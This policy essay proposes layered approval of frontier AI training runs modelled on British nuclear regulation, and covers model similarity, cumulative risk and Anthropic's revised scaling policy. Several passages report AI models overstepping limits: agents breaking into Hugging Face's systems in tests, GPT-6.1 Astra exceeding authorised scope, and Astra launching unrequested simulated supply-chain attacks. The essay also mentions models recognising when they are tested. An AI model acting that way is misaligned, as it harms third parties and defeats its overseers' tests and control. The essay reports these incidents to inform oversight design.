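A general permit replaces the individual decision in ordinary cases, whereas a positive justification decision in radiation protection comes before the individual decision and does not itself allow anyone to act. A layered system for AI could use both, with a justification decision for each class of models, individual permits for major training runs and general permits for minor ones.

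### The layers for a nuclear power station

Britain already has a layered system for regulating nuclear power. *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for applicants, explains how the layers work together.

The government decides whether the class of reactor is justified. A company can enter the licensing process before this decision if it has a credible plan to obtain one, but it cannot operate the reactor without it.

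Regulators can also examine a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site, through a voluntary generic design assessment. The full version has three increasingly detailed steps, and a successful design receives a Design Acceptance Confirmation. The assessment assumes a range of site conditions, called the generic site envelope. A company building within that range can start from the existing safety case, while a company with a more difficult site may have to do further analysis or redesign the plant. The conclusions generally hold for ten years. If a company skips the generic assessment, ONR examines the design during licensing instead, but it will not accept an application without any design review.

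ONR grants the site licence to a named company for a defined site. It considers whether the site is suitable and whether the company has the staff, management and emergency plans to run it safely. It may require a period of "shadow working", in which the company follows its procedures as if it already had the licence. The company cannot transfer the licence, and a change of ownership requires a new licence.

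A licensed company must still submit a safety case and get ONR's permission at each hold point ONR sets for building and starting the reactor. Hold points typically come before the company pours the first concrete for buildings that matter to nuclear safety, before it brings in nuclear fuel, and before it starts the chain reaction. ONR can grant the licence before seeing the full safety report for construction, because the company will need that report to get past the first hold point.

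### Licensing the developer

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the site licence. According to ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. A developer licence could fill this gap by permitting a company to do a kind of work, such as training frontier models, without approving any particular model. It could be part of a larger system or replace decisions about individual models altogether.

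In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the most developed case for concentrating on companies. They suggest applying the rules to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. They estimated that five to ten American companies were working at the frontier. They do not specifically propose licences. The duties could range from disclosure to the constant supervision that nuclear plants receive, and they take no position on which would be best.

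They argue that many hazards come from how a company works. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or a disloyal employee might sabotage a safety system, and a rule about the properties of models would cover neither. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of their examples, a company has a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Someone who assessed each model separately could miss the danger of using them together.

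Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory usually does not become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does next. An AI company keeps running and changing its models after release, so its conduct still affects their safety.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that it is hard to say what counts as a new model, since developers constantly retrain, combine and extend existing ones. Under their approach, a company would report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or add substantially to the risk of severe harm. The law would treat the result the same whether the company called it a new model or an update,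 which removes much of the difficulty of deciding where one training run ends and another begins. Officials would still have to judge which decisions were major, and Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that capabilities and risks would remain hard to measure.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends auditing a developer's practices as a whole, partly because a model can cause harm without being released. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. If that is right, a licence with broad standards may be more practical than a long technical checklist for each model. According to Lawfare, the American executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. The design proposed in Lawfare would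 bind all frontier developers.

Concentrating on large companies has a drawback, which Ball and Ramakrishnan accept. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule based on spending would miss the smaller companies that build them. A decision about a capability class would still apply to those companies.

The main objection to relying on a developer licence alone is that a well-run company may still propose an unsafe training run. A company with excellent security and honest managers might want to train the kind of long-term planning agent that Cohen and colleagues would forbid, and good management would not make that agent safe. A company's past conduct may also be a poor guide to what it will do under competitive pressure. ARI says that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

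Someone who favours licences could reply that a company should get one only if its internal procedures would reject such a run. But then the company would decide on the run, and the government would be trusting its judgement. British nuclear regulators do not trust licensed companies that much, and still make them wait at the hold points. The kind of disclosure Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest would alert the government to a dangerous run but would not stop it. A developer licence therefore seems more useful as an addition to the other layers than as a replacement for them, except perhaps for minor runs.

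### Whether a run is more like a patient or a reactor

A training run differs from a patient in several ways that affect what an individual check should do.

A patient generally receives both the benefit and the risk of a scan. Much of the benefit of a training run goes to the developer and its customers, while the harm may fall on people who had nothing to do with it. For example, agents in OpenAI's tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which was not taking part in those tests.

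A patient can also refuse, but most people who might be harmed by a training run do not know it is happening, and a developer could not ask them all. A government can decide on their behalf, but that is closer to granting planning permission for a factory than to obtaining a patient's consent.

Doctors also understand how patients differ, because they have long experience with the same procedures. A regulator has far fewer frontier training runs to learn from, and the developer usually designs each new run to produce a more capable model than the last.

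ICRP sets dose limits for the public but not for patients, and people outside a training run are in the position of the public. By ICRP's reasoning, the risk a run imposes on them should be limited, however large its benefits to others. Nobody can measure that risk as precisely as a dose of radiation, so the limit would probably consist of fixed conditions, such as a ban on live internet access during training.

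A reactor is a closer comparison. Its neighbours bear much of the risk, one company is responsible for it, and building it takes a lot of money and planning. The hazard also increases in stages. ONR notes that the risk of nuclear damage may be negligible before fuel arrives on the site. A training run similarly becomes more hazardous when the model starts using tools, and the regulator could require approval before that stage.

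The comparison is weakest for the generic design assessment. Engineers can predict fairly well how a reactor of a known design will behave, but a developer's training plan is a much less reliable guide to what the model will be able to do.

Regulators could instead assess the training environment in advance, including its isolation from the internet and its monitoring, and approve it for models up to a stated level of ability. Later training runs could then rely on that approval, much as a company with an ordinary site can rely on an accepted reactor design. The developer would still have to forecast whether its model would stay within the approved level, and repeat its tests during training in case the forecast was wrong.

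### One run under three decisions

Suppose a company plans to train an existing model by reinforcement learning for ten weeks, mainly on long programming tasks. It expects the result to be able to break into well-protected software without human help. Under an imaginary law, it needs approval at three levels:

| Decision | What the regulator asks | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Class decision | Do models with this ability do more good than harm, taking into account possible theft and release? | No developer may build one |
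| Developer licence | Can this company protect its models, notice misbehaviour and stop a run? | This company may not train any model in the class |
| Run check | Does this run fit the class and the licence, and are its precautions adequate? | This run may not start or continue |

A refusal at any level blocks the run. The class decision would depend largely on whether such models help defenders more than attackers. The licence would depend on evidence about the company, such as security tests and past incidents. The run check would depend on the training plan and the forecast of the model's abilities.

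Suppose the regulator has approved the class, on condition that developers keep the parameters private and train the models without live internet access. The company has also obtained its licence, after a month of shadow working in which inspectors staged a theft and an emergency shutdown. The inspectors read the training plan and refuse permission because some tasks require the model to download code from a public website. The company copies the code to its own isolated servers, applies again and gets approval, with a hold point after four weeks.

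At the hold point, tests show that the model has become much better at AI research than the company predicted. It can now do most of the work of designing its successor. The regulator has never approved models with that ability, and the inspectors cannot approve the new class because they only check whether a run fits an existing approval. Training stops until the regulator decides on the class. The company may lose months because of an honest mistake in its forecast.

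The company could ask for an exception like the one that lets British clinicians use a procedure outside every approved class. Its case would be much weaker, because a clinician makes the exception for the person who will bear the risk, while the company's exception would mostly put other people at risk.

Suspending the licence can also stop a run that has no faults of its own. Suppose the model develops as predicted, but an employee steals and sells another model's parameters. The regulator suspends the company's licence, which stops this run and the company's others in the class. A check limited to the run's own plan might have missed the problem, because the theft involved a different model.

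### Whether the general decision becomes a formality

One objection to layered approval is that once the regulator has approved a class of models, developers and officials spend their time on particular applications and start to see the question of whether anyone should build such models as settled.

British nuclear policy may be moving in that direction. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommends eliminating justification for new light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, because other stages already serve its purpose. The government has endorsed the report of the taskforce behind the review, according to ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026). World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations* reports that the government expects to complete all its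 reforms by the end of 2027. ONR's guide of April 2026 still lists justification among the requirements.

The recommendation may be sensible for light-water reactors, because operators have decades of experience with them and the government considers the need for nuclear power in its energy policy. For frontier AI, the class decision might be the only stage at which anyone asks whether a class of models is worth building. The developer licence and the run check would mainly concern safety, so if the class decision became a formality, nobody would consider the overall value of the projects.

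An expiry date would help prevent this. General permits under the Clean Water Act last for five years, and Biber and Ruhl point out that an agency can simply let one lapse. An agency can also combine information from individual applications to see the wider effects of an activity, which can help with the general decision. If a dozen runs all produced models more capable than their developers had predicted, for example, the regulator would have good reason to reconsider the class.

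Brundage and colleagues suggest that each audit state the assumptions behind its findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. The same safeguard could work for approvals. A class approval might assume that nobody has stolen a model of that kind. After a theft, the approval would lapse without anyone having to argue for a review, and supporters of the class would have to make their case again. A lapse could stop a great deal of work at short notice, so the regulator would have to choose the assumptions carefully.

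### Whether the layers repeat one another

Layered approval can also waste time by making companies answer the same questions repeatedly. The nuclear review criticises "excessive and duplicative project-by-project analysis" in planning. Linklaters' *UK nuclear regulatory reform*, a law firm's briefing, notes that each British project needs separate approvals even if it uses the same design as another. In the AI example, the regulator could ask about the security of the parameters when it decides on the class, when it licenses the company, and again when it checks the run.

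The usual remedy is for officials at each stage to rely on earlier work and examine only what is new. When a British company uses a reactor design that has passed the full generic assessment, it has to show that its plant is substantially the same and justify any differences. ONR has also published a policy on using foreign regulators' assessments. In the United States, the Army Corps of Engineers has a general permit for certain offshore oil and gas structures, partly because another agency already regulates their environmental effects. An AI regulator could likewise inspect a company's main training cluster when granting the licence and later check only for changes.

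An early mistake can then affect every later decision. In the example, all three decisions depend partly on how capable the model will be. If officials use the same forecast from the developer at every stage and it is too low, the three approvals may provide little more protection than one. Officials could reuse an inspection of a building or a company's management for some time, but they would need to test the model's abilities again during the run.

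## When two models are alike enough to share one decision

Supporters of a general approval accept that one decision will cover models that nobody has built yet. This is reasonable only if those models share whatever made the first ones worth approving. People who want a separate decision on every training run doubt that frontier models are so alike. British officials and the nuclear industry have had much the same disagreement about reactors since 2008.

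### The British test

When one decision covers a whole class of radiation uses, the UK government expects the members of that class to have "broadly similar" benefits and harms. Officials may make a class wide or narrow, and they can attach conditions that exclude dissimilar cases.

The government's example of a broad class is industrial radiography, in which engineers use X-rays or radioactive sources to look for hidden flaws in metal parts. Radiography in fixed installations and radiography with portable equipment are narrower types within that class.

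Nuclear power generation is also a very broad class, but the government considers a single decision on it unlikely because power station designs could differ substantially in their benefits and harms. It would still accept one decision on several similar designs if the evidence showed no major disparity in the "scale and balance" of their benefits and harms. Two reactors can differ in scale and still have the same balance, for example if one produces a third of the other's electricity and a third of its waste.

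### How Britain divided up its reactors

In June 2008 the Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, asked the government to approve a single class of water-cooled reactors with "evolutionary designs", and named four designs in it. In Areva's EPR and Westinghouse's AP1000, the cooling water stays liquid under high pressure and heats a second circuit that makes the steam. In GE-Hitachi's ESBWR, the water boils inside the reactor. The Canadian ACR-1000 used heavy water, a rarer form of water, to slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction.

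Officials thought these were four classes and consulted the public on that view. In November 2009 the Secretary of State determined that the EPR was a new class of its own. Before the final decisions in October 2010, one company withdrew its design from the regulators' technical assessment and another suspended its involvement. The government approved the two remaining designs, the EPR and the AP1000, in separate decisions. It later approved a third, the UK Advanced Boiling Water Reactor.

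Much of the reasoning in the UK government's EPR decision would apply to any large water-cooled reactor. The Secretary of State relied on the need for low-carbon electricity, the security of uranium supplies, and the legal limits on the public's radiation dose. He found that the EPR's waste differed somewhat from existing waste but did not need a different technical solution. Some of the evidence was specific to the EPR, such as its output of 1,600 to 1,660 megawatts and an assessment of whether its spent fuel could go into a deep repository.

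The most recent case began in July 2024, when the association applied for a decision on Rolls-Royce's Small Modular Reactor, a pressurised water reactor that the company hopes to make in a standardised way. British law treats a class of practice as new if nobody in the country carried out a practice of that class before 6 February 2018 and the government has not already approved it. Britain already had a pressurised water reactor at Sizewell, and the government had approved the EPR and AP1000. Whether the Rolls-Royce reactor was new therefore depended on how broadly officials defined the class.

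The UK government put the question to the public in autumn 2025 and received 50 responses, 40 of them from individuals. Just over half agreed that the class was new, about 20% thought it already existed, and a similar share were unsure. Many in the last two groups pointed to similarities with existing pressurised water reactors. The sample was small and self-selected, so it is poor evidence of public opinion, but the responses suggest that people can read the same application and disagree about whether two reactors are alike.

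The government concluded that the class was new because no small modular reactor was operating in the UK and the design differed from the larger ones it had already approved. The first reason seems weak, since it would apply to the first unit of almost any new design. The second depends on what the comparison is for. In discussing carbon emissions, the government noted that the reactor uses industry-standard fuel and a conventional steam cycle, which makes it similar enough to earlier reactors for existing estimates for nuclear power to be relevant.

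Some respondents wanted an even narrower class that would specify the site, or whether the reactor would take its cooling water from a river or the sea. The government declined because other regulators assess local impacts separately. When drawing classes, officials can ignore a difference between two members if somebody will examine it later.

According to the UK government's *Nuclear justification approved for Rolls-Royce Small Modular Reactor* (2026), the approval was published on 13 March 2026, and both Houses of Parliament then had to approve the regulations that would put it into effect.

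### Room for later versions

A class that names one design could become outdated as soon as engineers improve that design. In its 2008 consultation, the government asked how it should accommodate changes to the named reactors. The regulations that approved the EPR in 2010 address this by also approving any other class that is a development of the EPR practice and is so similar that the balance of benefits and harms "does not materially differ".

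Under this clause, the EPR's designers can improve a pump or a control system without a new decision, but they cannot make a drastic redesign that makes accidents much more likely. A rival's reactor would not qualify even if it were nearly identical, because it would not be a development of the EPR.

The clause also compares every later version with the EPR itself, not with the previous version. Otherwise a long series of small changes could extend the approval to a very different reactor. But the clause sets no numerical threshold for a material difference, so somebody still has to judge whether a change is material.

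### Proposals for a wider class

The nuclear industry's original request has since gained support. NIRAB, a board that advises the government on nuclear research, suggested in its *Review of nuclear new build approval processes* (2022) considering whole groups of technologies, such as pressurised water reactors or high-temperature gas-cooled reactors, instead of individual designs. It also wanted the government to avoid duplicating other approvals and, if it kept the existing system, to prepare to assess several applications at once.

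The UK government's 2025 Nuclear Regulatory Review made a stronger case, noting that officials do not treat other radiation technologies this way. The manufacturer of a new CT scanner has to meet technical and safety standards but does not have to prove that medical imaging is worthwhile. The review attributed the separate treatment of reactors to the 2009 determination and not directly to the law. It cited a legal opinion by the barrister Stephen Tromans, who concluded that officials could approve a broad class without examining each reactor technology.

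The taskforce also argued that separate decisions protect nobody, because the nuclear and environmental regulators examine the same issues later in more detail. A project with both planning permission and a site licence could hardly do more harm than good. The United States, Canada, France and Japan have no separate justification process. In Britain each application costs the environment department about £750,000 and the developer up to the same amount.

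The taskforce therefore proposed a single determination for light-water reactors. Its wording is close to that of the class the industry requested in 2008, but without the restriction to evolutionary designs. The taskforce also wanted a law under which planning permission, a site licence or completion of the second step of the generic design assessment would count as proof that a nuclear installation was justified. This would go further than widening the class, because it would remove the need for a separate justification decision.

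In its response, the UK government agreed with the aim but preferred to keep the existing procedure and enlarge the class. It promised to work with the state-owned company Great British Energy – Nuclear on an application, within six months, for a determination covering all light-water reactors. It would consider changing the law if that proved impossible. The response appeared on the same day as the Rolls-Royce decision, in which the government treated one light-water reactor as a new class.

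The test of broad similarity did not change between 2008 and 2026, and it is loose enough to support either position. The main change is in how much officials trust the other stages of regulation to deal with differences between designs. This makes the taskforce's argument weaker for AI, because its case for a wide class depends on every reactor also going through a site licence, a planning decision and a detailed technical assessment. Frontier AI developers face no equivalent checks before they build a model, so a wide approval would leave many differences between models unexamined.

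### Related models that behave differently

Under the British test, two AI models could share a decision if building and using one would do about as much good, and about as much harm, as building and using the other. A similar name, size or design would not be enough.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of releasing Astra, after the newer model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A government that had approved Astra and all its updates would have approved a model that OpenAI considered unfit for public release.

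This is good evidence against extending an approval automatically, but weaker evidence against putting the two models in one class. OpenAI had already built GPT-6.1 Astra and decided only against releasing it. It found the fault by testing that particular model, which is the purpose of an individual check in a layered system. A supporter of classes could still argue for deciding only once whether models with Astra's abilities are worth building.

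The UK's AI Security Institute measured a large difference between two other OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the victims later install. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and their targets were outside the assigned task. The tests were fully simulated, and OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests were off.

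A model needs both the skill and the inclination to carry out such an attack, so these percentages do not show how much of the difference came from skill. OpenAI had rated Sol High and Astra Critical in cybersecurity, so a class defined by capability could separate them, but a class of all models above a compute threshold might include both.

OpenAI's own tests with planted targets gave the opposite ranking, with Sol attacking in most of the hardest cases and Astra in none. The tasks and conditions differed, so both sets of results may be correct. But a regulator that relied on either set alone would be misled about how the two models compare.

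Instructions can matter more than the choice of model. In the institute's exercises with apparently accidental internet access, Astra attacked outside targets about thirty times as often when its instructions did not mention the internet as when they ruled it out. In the supply-chain test, Astra and Sol differed by less than fivefold. The comparison is rough because the exercises differed, but it suggests that an approval should cover a model only under stated conditions of use.

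British classes already describe activities as well as machines, such as generating power with a certain type of reactor. An AI class could similarly be defined as training models with Astra's abilities in isolated environments and supplying them to people who repair software. A developer that published the parameters for anyone to download would be carrying on a different activity with the same model.

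### Models that share most of their training

Derived models are the best case for sharing a decision. If a developer spends an afternoon training an existing model to be more polite, nearly all of the new version's knowledge still comes from training that the regulator has already considered. Tests of the original model are still informative, and people will use the new version for much the same purposes, so a fresh decision would mostly repeat the old one.

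The amount of training two models share is a poor measure of how similar they are. In the invented history of training runs, the team working on software flaws started from a checkpoint trained with 2.15 × 10^26 FLOP and added 5 × 10^24. Only about 2% of the resulting model's training was new, but its sole purpose was to strengthen a dangerous ability.

NIRAB describes a similar problem with reactors. A small reactor may use a standard, well-understood fuel but arrange it differently or expose new materials to it. Operating experience with older reactors then leaves a gap in the evidence, even though most of the technology is familiar.

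The European Commission has had to decide when a modified AI model counts as new. Its 2025 guidelines deal with companies that modify a general-purpose model made by somebody else. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model, with legal duties of its own, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses computing power as an indicator of such a change:

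compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

If the company cannot find out how much compute the original took, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the law's threshold for presuming systemic risk in an entire model. If another company had trained the branch for finding software flaws, it would have used far less than a third. Very long extra training on ordinary legal documents could use more than a third without making a model more dangerous.

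The Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If GPT-6.1 Astra came from the same pre-training run as Astra, the two would presumably count as one model.

These rules are sensible in a law that imposes continuing duties, because the duties apply however often the developer changes the model. They would work badly in a law that requires permission to build. A developer with approval for one pre-training run could, without applying again, use reinforcement learning to add abilities the regulator had never considered.

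### A similarity clause for models

The British clause for the EPR is a better starting point because it requires both descent from an approved design and a similar balance of benefits and harms. An AI version would need to be more specific, since a small change in training can have a large effect. It might provide that the approval of one model also covers a later model if:

1. the developer makes the later model from the approved one, or from a checkpoint of it, using only training that it has described to the regulator;
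2. the highest plausible estimate of each dangerous ability stays within the level that the regulator approved;
3. the later model takes serious unauthorised actions no more often than the approved one in the same tests, within a stated margin;
4. the developer keeps the same safeguards and the same limits on tools, users and access to the parameters;
5. the later model has the same main uses, and is about as useful for them.

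The approval would stop covering the later model as soon as new evidence showed that it no longer met one of these conditions.

Before training, a regulator can only forecast a model's abilities and conduct, so the approval would have to be provisional, with tests at agreed checkpoints. If the partly trained model failed a test, the developer would have to stop training and apply for a new decision. This step is less necessary under the British clause because engineers can compare two reactor designs fairly well on paper before anyone builds them.

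The clause would produce results like these:

| Later model | Covered by the approval? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Approved model with extra training in politeness | Probably | Its abilities and uses should hardly change, though tests must confirm its conduct |
| Branch trained to find software flaws | Probably not | The training should strengthen a dangerous ability, perhaps beyond the approved level |
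| Small private model distilled from the approved one | Probably, if the clause counts distillation as descent | It may have no ability that the larger model lacks |
| The same small model, published for download | No | Anyone could use it and remove its safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, if the regulator had approved Astra | No, on the reported test results | It was more likely to exceed what users had authorised |
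| A competitor's equally capable model | No | The competitor did not make it from the approved model |

The last result is defensible, even if the competitor may think it unfair, because the regulator tested a model trained on different data by different methods. Those tests are weaker evidence about how the competitor's model will behave. If a class decision has already established that models with these abilities are worth building, the competitor can rely on it, but its own training run would still need a separate check.

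### What a regulator would have to measure

To compare abilities, the regulator would have to give both models the same tasks, tools and computing power. Otherwise one model might seem more capable only because it had more time or better software. The comparison should also include each model's best results after testers have tried hard to improve them, because an attacker would do the same.

Comparing conduct takes more testing than one might expect. If an approved model takes serious unauthorised actions in 6.3% of runs and a later one does so in 29.2%, about thirty runs of each will usually reveal the difference. It is much harder to show that two models are nearly the same. A standard approximation for the number of runs needed with each model is:

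n ≈ 6.2 × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the rate of unauthorised actions, assumed to be the same for both models, and d is the largest increase the regulator will tolerate. The factor of 6.2 corresponds to a 5% chance of passing a model that is worse by d and a 20% chance of failing one that is no worse. If p is 6.3%, the regulator needs about 1,800 runs of each model to test for an increase of two percentage points, or about 290 to test for an increase of five.

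Rare behaviour requires far more testing. By a common rule of thumb, if a model does nothing seriously wrong in n independent runs, its true rate of serious misbehaviour could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. To be reasonably confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. They would also have to vary the tasks, since repeating one task thousands of times reveals little about how the model behaves on others.

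The regulator should also compare how often the two models recognise that they are being tested, since a later model's better record might come from recognising more of the tests.

Benefits are harder to compare than harms because they depend on what users do with a model, and most users will not have tried the later one. The developer could at least show that the later model performs the approved model's main tasks about as well. If it were much less useful, the balance of benefits and harms could change even if it were no more dangerous.

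Each version should be compared with the model the regulator originally approved, as under the EPR clause. If a developer could compare each version with the one before it, five increases of two percentage points would take the rate of unauthorised actions from 6.3% to 16.3% without any single increase exceeding the margin.

Some cases will be unclear however the clause is worded. In Britain, anyone may ask the Secretary of State to determine whether a practice belongs to a new or an existing class. An AI developer could likewise ask for a ruling after planning a training run but before using any computing power on it. If the regulator could not tell from the plan whether the model would be similar enough, the developer would have to apply for a new decision.

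## Whether risk builds up across separate approvals

A regulator could judge every training run sensibly and still allow a large total risk, because small chances of disaster add up. Supporters of a single decision on the whole field often make this argument. Supporters of run-by-run decisions can reply that a series of safe runs is safe, but this holds only if the regulator limits each run to a much smaller risk than it would accept for the whole series.

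### The arithmetic of repeated risk

Suppose every run has the same chance p of causing a disaster, and no run affects any other. The chance that one run ends without a disaster is 1 − p, and the chance that all n runs do is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Risk of each run | Total over 10 runs | Total over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10% | about 63% |
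| 0.1% | about 1% | about 10% |
| 0.01% | about 0.1% | about 1% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real risk of a frontier training run. To keep the total risk under 1% over 100 runs, a regulator could allow each run a risk of only about 0.01%. One run with a 1% risk would reach that limit by itself.

Nuclear regulators set limits for each reactor. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, American operators must show that the yearly risk of serious damage to the reactor core is below 1 in 10,000, and that the yearly risk of a large radioactive release is below 1 in a million. If 100 reactors only just met these limits for 40 years, the chance of at least one damaged core would be about 33%, and the chance of a large release about 0.4%. Neither limit restricts how many reactors a country may have. Nor does a British justification decision,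 because it covers a design rather than a number of units.

Assessing each reactor's risk separately is tolerable partly because the limit on large radioactive releases is strict, and partly because a country can recover from a reactor accident. People who fear that the first AI disaster could be irreversible have more reason to care about the total risk across approvals.

### When one run affects another

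The formula overstates the total if the runs share a hidden flaw. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a training method used by every developer is flawed, and that the flaw would give each run a 50% chance of disaster. If the method is sound, the runs are harmless. Each run on its own has a 1% risk, but the chance of at least one disaster in 100 runs is only about 2%, which is the chance that the method is flawed.

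Both calculations give an expected one disaster per 100 runs. If the runs share a flaw, however, about half of them fail together. That would be worse than scattered failures if society could cope with one disaster but not with dozens.

A shared flaw also affects how much a regulator can learn from experience. In this example, ten safe runs in a row would almost rule out the flaw. But if the flaw caused harm only in models above a certain level of ability, the regulator would learn nothing about it from a long record of safe runs with weaker models.

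The total can also be lower because developers learn from each run and improve their defences. If the first run has a risk of 1% and each run cuts the next one's risk by a tenth, the total over 100 runs is about 9.5%, and further runs add almost nothing. If each run instead raises the next one's risk by a fiftieth, because abilities grow faster than safeguards, the total is about 96%. A new model may also reduce risks from older ones, for example by helping defenders repair software, and refusing it could then raise the total.

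Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the probability of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed as in a dice roll, and that good choices can make it very small. The formula allows for this, since p may differ from run to run. But the total risk over a long series stays low only if the risk of each run starts very low or keeps falling fast enough. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that this will continue.

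### Small decisions with a large result

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn published an essay called "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". One of his examples was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Travellers chose between the train and other transport one journey at a time, and too few took the train to keep it running. Residents might have paid to keep the railway because it was the only reliable way to reach the town in bad weather, but nobody had to consider its survival when deciding how to make a single trip.

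Each of these decisions was reasonable, but none took account of their combined effect. Approvals of frontier AI models could add up in the same way. Suppose each new model takes over a little more AI research, so that fewer people know how to do it themselves. No single training run would make enough difference for a regulator to refuse it, but after many runs there might be too few experts left to check the models' work.

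Kahn's travellers had no practical way to decide together, whereas a regulator sees every application. The regulator would repeat their mistake only if its rules made it judge the effects of each training run in isolation. Kahn's argument therefore supports a broader test for each run as much as it supports one decision for the whole field.

### Several developers judging the same hazard

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem, which they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people could each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement of whether it would do good. The action happens if even one of them favours it, so the decision falls to the most optimistic person, who is the most likely to have overestimated the benefits or overlooked a danger.

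Suppose a certain kind of model would do more harm than good. Five developers study the matter separately, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that the model is worth building. The chance that at least one of them builds it is:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

All five may be careful and well-meaning. If they relied on the same misleading tests, their mistakes would overlap and the chance would be closer to 20%. Real developers also profit from going ahead, which probably makes each of them more likely to err in that direction.

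Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem. If the model were worth building and each developer had a 20% chance of wrongly opposing it, at least one would block it 67% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong only about 6% of the time, whether or not the model was worth building, as long as the developers' mistakes were independent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg likewise recommended that people in this position discuss the decision or defer to the group.

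A regulator could prevent risk from building up across approvals by judging the hazard once for a whole class of models. If it judged the same hazard separately for each of five applicants, risk would still build up to the extent that its mistakes differed between applications. However, a wrong approval for the whole class would apply to every developer at once.

### Comparing each model with its rivals

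Risk can also build up if a regulator or developer looks only at marginal risk, the risk each model adds. Suppose the models already available create a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and a regulator approves any new model that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points. One company's model raises the risk to 1.2%. A competitor then compares its model with that one and raises the risk to 1.4%. After ten such approvals the yearly risk is 3%, although every model passed the test.

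Companies can leave most of the risk uncounted when they compare their models with what competitors are about to build. Suppose two companies each plan a model that attackers could use to cause a catastrophe. The risk would be 2% if one of the models existed and 2.1% if both did. Each company expects the other to go ahead, so each correctly calculates that its own model would add only 0.1 percentage points. These marginal risks add up to 0.2 points, but the companies together have created a risk of 2.1%.

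### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. The original 2023 version described a commitment not to train or release dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This was a test of absolute risk, and it implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable, whatever its competitors did.

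The policy had exceptions, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, from 2024, also allowed this when a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

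In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the general pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now requires a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
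- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic must delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Anthropic's policy does not require a delay when a competitor is close behind and has weak precautions, even though the danger from the whole industry may be greatest then. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing safeguards against biological and chemical weapons regardless of what others do. In April it clarified that it could also pause in other situations, and the July version adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

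Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. Anthropic argues in its policy that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

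Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, though the tests did not show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. RAND had described its highest level of security for model parameters as "currently not possible".

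The new policy does require some openness about total risk. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of all its released models and some internal ones. It must say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk competitors have already created. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, which is close to ICRP's idea of justification. If an argument about marginal risk is a major part of a decision to go ahead, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. These rules make a rising total harder to overlook, but they do not set a maximum.

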